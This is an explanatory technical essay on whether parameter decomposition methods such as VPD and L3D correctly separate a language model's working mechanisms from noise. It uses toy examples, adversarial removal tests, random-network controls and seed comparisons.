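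Storing the live subcomponents takes between 15.3 and 38.3 million numbers, or 54% to 135% of the 28.3 million in the original matrices. The total depends on how many are of each kind, since a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix.

The figure of 54% of rank does not show that the other 46% of the model is noise. The five-feature network has five live subcomponents, although W has a rank of only 2. Each subcomponent takes seven numbers to store, so together they take 35, while W itself has ten, all of which are needed. A high storage figure can therefore result simply from overlap between mechanisms, because describing them separately takes more numbers.

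Rank also does not measure a share of the weights, since a square matrix cut to half its rank keeps three quarters of its degrees of freedom. The tests in the table do not establish that the live subcomponents are sufficient on their own, because none of them removes only the dead ones. The test with a loss of 2.72 nats kept all 38,912 subcomponents. The tests that removed the dead ones also removed live ones wherever they scored too low, and the loss rose to at least 2.94 nats.

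The definition of "dead" also affects the result. A subcomponent would count as dead if it stored a rare fact and the model needed it completely, but on only one token in two million. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the average importances usually have a sharp gap between live and dead subcomponents, which suggests that few are near the threshold. But with their other definition, the largest possible share of rank falls from 54% to between 35 and 38%.

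### Where the noise could be

The remainder is small. Its average squared entry is 0.0000024, so a typical entry is about 0.0015. This doesn't mean that the model contains little noise, because VPD penalises noise only in the remainder. In the opening example, leaving (−0.1, 0.1) in the remainder would add 100,000 to the training loss, while moving it into a dead subcomponent or the working part would add nothing.

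Bushnaq and colleagues allowed only 512 subcomponents for each of the eight query and key matrices. If these matrices have full rank, at least 256 directions in each must stay in the remainder, regardless of their function. Across the eight matrices, that is 11% of the total rank of all 24 matrices. This may help explain why the penalty on the remainder still made up 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6 at the end of training.

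A small remainder isn't necessarily irrelevant either. A 768×3072 remainder with entries of this typical size could contain about ten signals with a strength of 0.75, which would be undetectable among the singular values of a random matrix but could still matter to the network. Removing the remainder raises the loss only slightly, which is better evidence than its size that it is irrelevant.

The 28,940 dead subcomponents could contain much more than the remainder does. Because the remainder is small, any sizeable part of a matrix that the live subcomponents don't cover must be in the dead ones. In the second layer's query matrix, the live subcomponents cover at most 15 directions, so the rest of the matrix would have to be mainly in the 497 dead ones. The rest could be a large amount of noise, or almost nothing if training had already shrunk the other directions.

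The model's training included weight decay, which shrinks weights unless the loss gradient counteracts it. With the usual form of weight decay and the reported settings, a weight that nothing else changed would end at about a fifth of its starting size, so weight decay would have removed most of the noise left from initialization, but not all.

Live subcomponents can contain noise too. Each one responds to an input direction v, and v can include any amount of a direction absent from the matrix's inputs. Adding that direction changes neither the output nor the importance scores, so VPD has no basis for selecting (1, 1) over (0.9, 1.1) as the working part.

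This freedom may be one reason repeated runs disagree. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different random seeds, subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.28 with their closest matches in another run. Identical subcomponents would score 1, and untrained ones scored 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has many equally faithful decompositions, in which case disagreement between runs would not be a sign of noise.

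Interference between features also ends up in live subcomponents. VPD can set aside weights that have no effect, but not weights whose only effect is harmful. For example, when features 1 and 3 of the five-feature network are active together, the network's output wrongly indicates that feature 2 is active. Removing the second column of W would correct this mistake, but a decomposition has to reproduce the original network's outputs, mistakes included, so the second column would have to count as needed on that input.

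### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) describes L3D, a method whose criterion does not account for noise in the weights. L3D compares a network's outputs on two inputs and calculates the gradient of the difference, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights would affect that difference most. It repeats this for many pairs of inputs and learns a set of directions, so that each gradient can be approximately rebuilt from a few of them. The directions don't have to add up to the weights.

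In the opening example, the gradients for a and b are always equal, so every gradient points along (1, 1). L3D would find that direction but not the component (−0.1, 0.1), however large it was.

L3D also recovered the five mechanisms of the five-feature network, with a reconstruction error of 19% that Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference. They then used it to find 100 directions in one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories. One direction mainly affected what the model predicts after "Thank", and another what it predicts after "Once upon". The error was 40%, meaning that the missing part of a gradient was 40% as long as the gradient. They suggest that using so few directions may have contributed to this error.

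L3D therefore leaves a different kind of remainder, the part of a gradient that it doesn't reconstruct. Changing the weights along that part would change the network's outputs, so it can't be functionally irrelevant. It consists of interference or of mechanisms the method failed to describe.

Gradients are also reliable only for small changes. In the network that outputs w₁w₂x, both gradients are zero when both weights are zero, so L3D would find nothing there, even though moving both weights together changes the output. Chrisman and colleagues tested this limit on a toy network that squares its inputs. Moving the weights along one learned direction mostly affected the matching output, but larger moves also began to affect other outputs. L3D's directions do not add up to a network, so one cannot discard the leftover, run the model and measure the loss, as one can with VPD.

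## Testing whether the discarded part is noise

A decomposition can reproduce every output of a network on its training data and still be completely wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example. For each text in the training data, they invent a part that gives the right output on that text and mark it as needed only there. They then add a last part, equal to the original weights minus all the invented parts, and mark it as never needed. The parts add up to the original weights, each text needs only one of them, and every output is right. But the invented parts are only a lookup table of the training data, so they contain nothing about how the network works and are useless on new text.

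Suppose a network has weights (2, 1), so its output is 2x₁ + x₂, and the data consists of three inputs.

| Input | Right output | Invented part | Output of that part alone | Output of all three invented parts, without the leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 7) | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (−4, 1) | 1 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | (5, −2) | 3 | 9 |

The 7 and the −4 are arbitrary because they multiply an input of zero. The invented parts add up to (3, 6), so the leftover is (−1, −5).

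The last column shows why VPD requires unneeded parts to be removable in any combination. On the input (1, 0), only the first invented part counts as needed, so the output should stay at 2 no matter which of the others are removed. But removing only the leftover changes it to 3. The true parts, (2, 0) and (0, 1), pass the test because the second contributes nothing on (1, 0), so removing any fraction of it doesn't change the output.

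The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of parts explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. With the true parts, combining the explanations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (2, 1), which is the whole network. Combining the invented parts for the same two inputs gives (−2, 8), which is wrong on both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up from single texts to narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole model.

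Removing VPD's remainder from the 67-million-weight model raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but this doesn't rule out a lookup table. The table could be in the dead subcomponents, which stayed in place during the test. Ruling it out also requires removing different combinations of unneeded subcomponents.

Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to replace all four MLP blocks of the same model at once, with each transcoder receiving slightly wrong signals from the ones before it. The best set raised the loss by 0.32 nats. When the transcoders received the original model's signals instead, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2 nats. The transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLP blocks. VPD's subcomponents raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats whichever signals they received.

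### Random and adversarial removals

Random masks test only a narrow range of combinations. At a typical position, VPD marks about 38,700 of its 38,912 subcomponents as unneeded, and a random mask sets each of these to a random strength between 0 and 1. Because there are so many, their average strength is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51. A random mask will almost never remove nearly all of them, or keep only those that push the output in a particular direction.

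An adversarial optimiser searches for such combinations. It calculates how each mask affects the KL divergence from the original predictions, moves every mask a small step in the direction that increases the divergence, and repeats. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition the same way but without adversarial masks, it did worse, especially when the unneeded subcomponents were almost fully removed.

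To evaluate the finished decomposition, they ran the optimiser from scratch on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, using the same masks for every text.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original predictions (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks gave a divergence of about 0.24 nats in a slightly easier test, which masked only some of the matrices at a time. Assigning equal probability to every token would give roughly 8 nats. After 160 steps, the masked model does far worse than that, although the optimiser has altered only parts that VPD classifies as partly or wholly unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more.

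The choice of test also affects which parts seem to matter for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her", using different masks during the search.

| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents kept | "her" with the rest removed | "her" under random masks | "her" under adversarial masks |
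|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all unneeded parts together | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two clear pathways, one carrying the femaleness of "princess" and the other responding to the verb, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, which is a sign that something is missing. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the pathways that favour other words. Most of the other 144 subcomponents probably help suppress those pathways, and a search without an adversary would have discarded them as irrelevant. A search using only random masks kept 14 subcomponents, which failed the adversarial test just as badly.

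The researchers say in a post about the work that this casts doubt on most methods for finding subnetworks, since those methods usually have no adversary. The larger set doesn't fully account for the original model's behavior either, because it predicts "her" with near certainty when the rest of the model is removed, while the original gives "her" a much lower probability.

### When the test is too strict

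An adversary with no limits would reject even a correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a theoretical network that stores more circuits than it has neurons and uses only a few at a time. Each unused circuit adds a little interference to the output, but these contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the network still works.

Suppose the correct output is 1 and each of 10,000 unused circuits adds either 0.001 or −0.001. The table shows how much removing different circuits changes the output.

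| What happens to the unused circuits | Typical change in output |
|---|---|
| All of them removed | 0.1 |
| Each reduced by a random fraction | 0.06 |
| Only the negative ones removed | 5 |
| The same circuits removed on an unrelated input | 0.07 |
| One combination chosen to raise the output on 128 inputs | 0.35 on average |

Removing only the negative contributions leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which add up to five times the correct output. The unused circuits therefore fail a strict standard under which any combination of them must be removable, and the decomposition would have to count them all as needed on every input. The effect of random removals grows with the square root of the number of circuits, while the worst-case effect grows in proportion to the number, so the problem gets worse in larger networks.

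The damaging combination depends on the exact signs of the interference on one input, so it has almost no effect on another. Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find systematic flaws, such as the false parts of a lookup table, instead of exploiting noise, so they make it use the same masks for many texts. During training, each position in a batch has its own masks, which carry over to the next batch, where the text is different.

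The last row of the table shows that sharing the masks limits how much the optimiser exploits noise but doesn't prevent it, so the divergence of 40 nats could come from false parts, accumulated interference, or both. The optimiser also chose its masks on the same 128 texts used to compute the score. Applying those masks to new text would help separate the explanations, because a systematic flaw should still do damage there, while masks tuned to interference should do much less.

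Making VPD's test stricter therefore rules out more false decompositions but also rejects more sound ones. Testing is also difficult because VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so its adversary can remove one subcomponent without another from the same mechanism. If their effects cancel when the mechanism isn't in use, removing both is harmless but removing only one is not.

### How much robustness is enough

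Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer, and suggest being guided by how people will use the decomposition. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that matter only for biology and expect the model to behave normally on other subjects. The set of removed subcomponents is very unlikely to match the interference on some unrelated text, and if it did, the model would perform worse only on that text. A decomposition is robust enough if the removals people make are unlikely to cause problems on the inputs they care about.

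This rule is sensible for planned edits, but it requires knowing in advance which removals and inputs will matter. Someone searching a model for hidden behaviour doesn't know which inputs trigger it. The rule also doesn't specify how many adversarial steps a decomposition has to survive, so two researchers could apply it to the same table and disagree about whether VPD passes.

Combining explanations gives a more definite test because it involves only certain combinations of parts. Researchers could keep the parts needed on one text, add back those needed on others, and check that the prediction on the first text doesn't change. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest something similar, which is to direct the adversary towards combinations of subcomponents that matter on other texts in the batch. They also think a better adversary could produce much more robust decompositions.

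They also propose replacing the nearly binary division into needed and unneeded parts with graded cut-offs. A network would learn how detailed a description must be before it has to include each subcomponent. In the example with 10,000 unused circuits, a description with a tolerance of 0.2 could usually omit all of them, while one with a tolerance of 0.01 could omit only about 100. The unused circuits would then be details that matter only at high accuracy, rather than noise or mechanism in an absolute sense.

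VPD's importance scores already allow graded cut-offs to a limited extent. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 increases the loss by only 0.08 nats, so the current scores offer a narrow range of detail. Graded cut-offs would still need a rule for choosing masks at each level, so they would not remove the dilemma.

### Networks with nothing learned

Control experiments apply a method to a case where the right answer is known. If a method finds structure in an untrained network that is as convincing as what it finds in a trained one, that structure is poor evidence of learned mechanisms.

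Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and they measured how well the explanation identified the tokens that activate the feature.

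The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model but differed more in small models. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise instead of consistent representations of words. The researchers suggest that language itself has a sparse structure that even random networks preserve or amplify, so a feature can be easy to explain without being learned.

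A different measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual scores can't show that autoencoders have found something in trained models, but not that the autoencoders find nothing.

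In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed some of its directions at random values, or kept them close to their random starting points, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The mildest restriction still lets up to 36% of each direction's squared length change, so that version is not a pure random control.

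Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose an untrained or shuffled network with VPD. This would be straightforward in principle, because VPD compares a network with its own original predictions, which don't have to be good. If a randomised copy of the 67-million-weight model also needed only about 205 subcomponents at each position, we could infer little about learned mechanisms from that small number. The sparsity would be much better evidence if the randomised copy needed thousands.

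A newly initialised model could be a poor control because it may give nearly equal probabilities to all tokens however its weights are changed, which would make almost every part look removable. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would keep their sizes and probably give a fairer comparison. Even this control would test for false structure rather than noise, because a random network's outputs can depend on all of its weights.

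The control also requires a second decomposition, which takes a lot of compute for large models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) used 2 billion tokens to train its decompositions of models as large as Qwen3-8B.

### Planting the answer

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They made each list of 100 numbers by adding together about 20 features from a set of 3,200. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

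The data contained no noise, so the 29% of the variance that the autoencoders failed to explain came entirely from real features, many of them rare. Treating the unexplained part as noise would have been wrong. The experiment concerns activations, but the same mistake is possible with parameter decomposition, because it also favours descriptions with few active parts.

Researchers have also tested parameter decomposition on networks with known mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues used several toy networks when they introduced SPD. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences and recovered the expected two-step circuit. These tests show that the method can find real mechanisms, but determining where it puts noise would require adding known noise first.

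Suppose a matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) copies its first two inputs, and its third input is always zero. Adding random numbers to the third column changes the rows to (1, 0, 0.3) and (0, 1, −0.5) without affecting any output. A good decomposition would find the original rows and put the added numbers in the remainder or in dead subcomponents. But a decomposition could also use the changed rows as its two working parts and leave no remainder.

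No removal test on this data can tell the two decompositions apart, but someone who had planted the noise could do so by comparing their rows with the true ones. The changed rows have cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.89 with the true rows, and the shortfall from 1 measures how much noise has leaked into the working parts. Repeating the test with different amounts of planted noise would show whether a small remainder means that a network has little noise.

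### Comparing seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues did compare decompositions of the same model from different random seeds. The table gives the average cosine similarity between closest matches.

| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD output directions | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's predictions | 0.44 |
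| Transcoders trained to copy each MLP block's output | 0.81 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is lower than the others partly because of how it is calculated. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their input directions multiplied by that of their output directions, so two moderate matches give a low score. The baseline of 0.01 for untrained subcomponents comes from VPD's starting values on the trained model, so it isn't a test on an untrained network.

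Agreement between seeds is weak evidence that a part is not noise, because every run decomposes the same network, which contains the same noise. Transcoders that copy an MLP block's whole output also have to copy its interference, which may contribute to their high agreement. VPD has more freedom because it has to preserve only the final predictions.

Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret, because two runs could divide a mechanism along different directions and still give exactly the same total. A more informative test of the discarded part would be to add the remainder to the dead subcomponents in each run and compare the totals. If the totals matched, the boundary between used and unused weights would be stable, even if the individual parts differed between runs.

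Retraining the network itself from a new seed, as Olah and colleagues did with their toy model, would instead test whether the same structure arises again. For VPD, this test would require matching subcomponents across networks by the text on which they matter, since separately trained networks can use different internal directions for the same feature.

### Looking for rare uses

Even if the boundary between the kept and discarded parts is stable, the discarded part could contain rare facts. Removing VPD's remainder raises average loss only slightly, but it could still remove many of these facts. Bushnaq and colleagues report average losses for VPD but no separate tests of rare facts, arithmetic or memorised passages. Performance on these suffered most when Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature weights.

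A suitable experiment would remove the remainder and all the dead subcomponents while keeping every live one whole. It would then test those abilities separately and examine the tokens whose predictions changed most. Damage would show that the discarded part contains something useful. Finding no damage would support calling it noise, but only for the kinds of input tested.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that could help check such experiments, because it deliberately leaves real mechanisms in the remainder. The method looks only for mechanisms that the network uses on a chosen set of target data. Everything the network needs for other data goes into the remainder, which stays fully switched on for that data. On the target data alone, this remainder would look like noise. An experiment that can't detect this remainder's function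 on other data would not be sensitive enough to show that VPD's remainder is noise.
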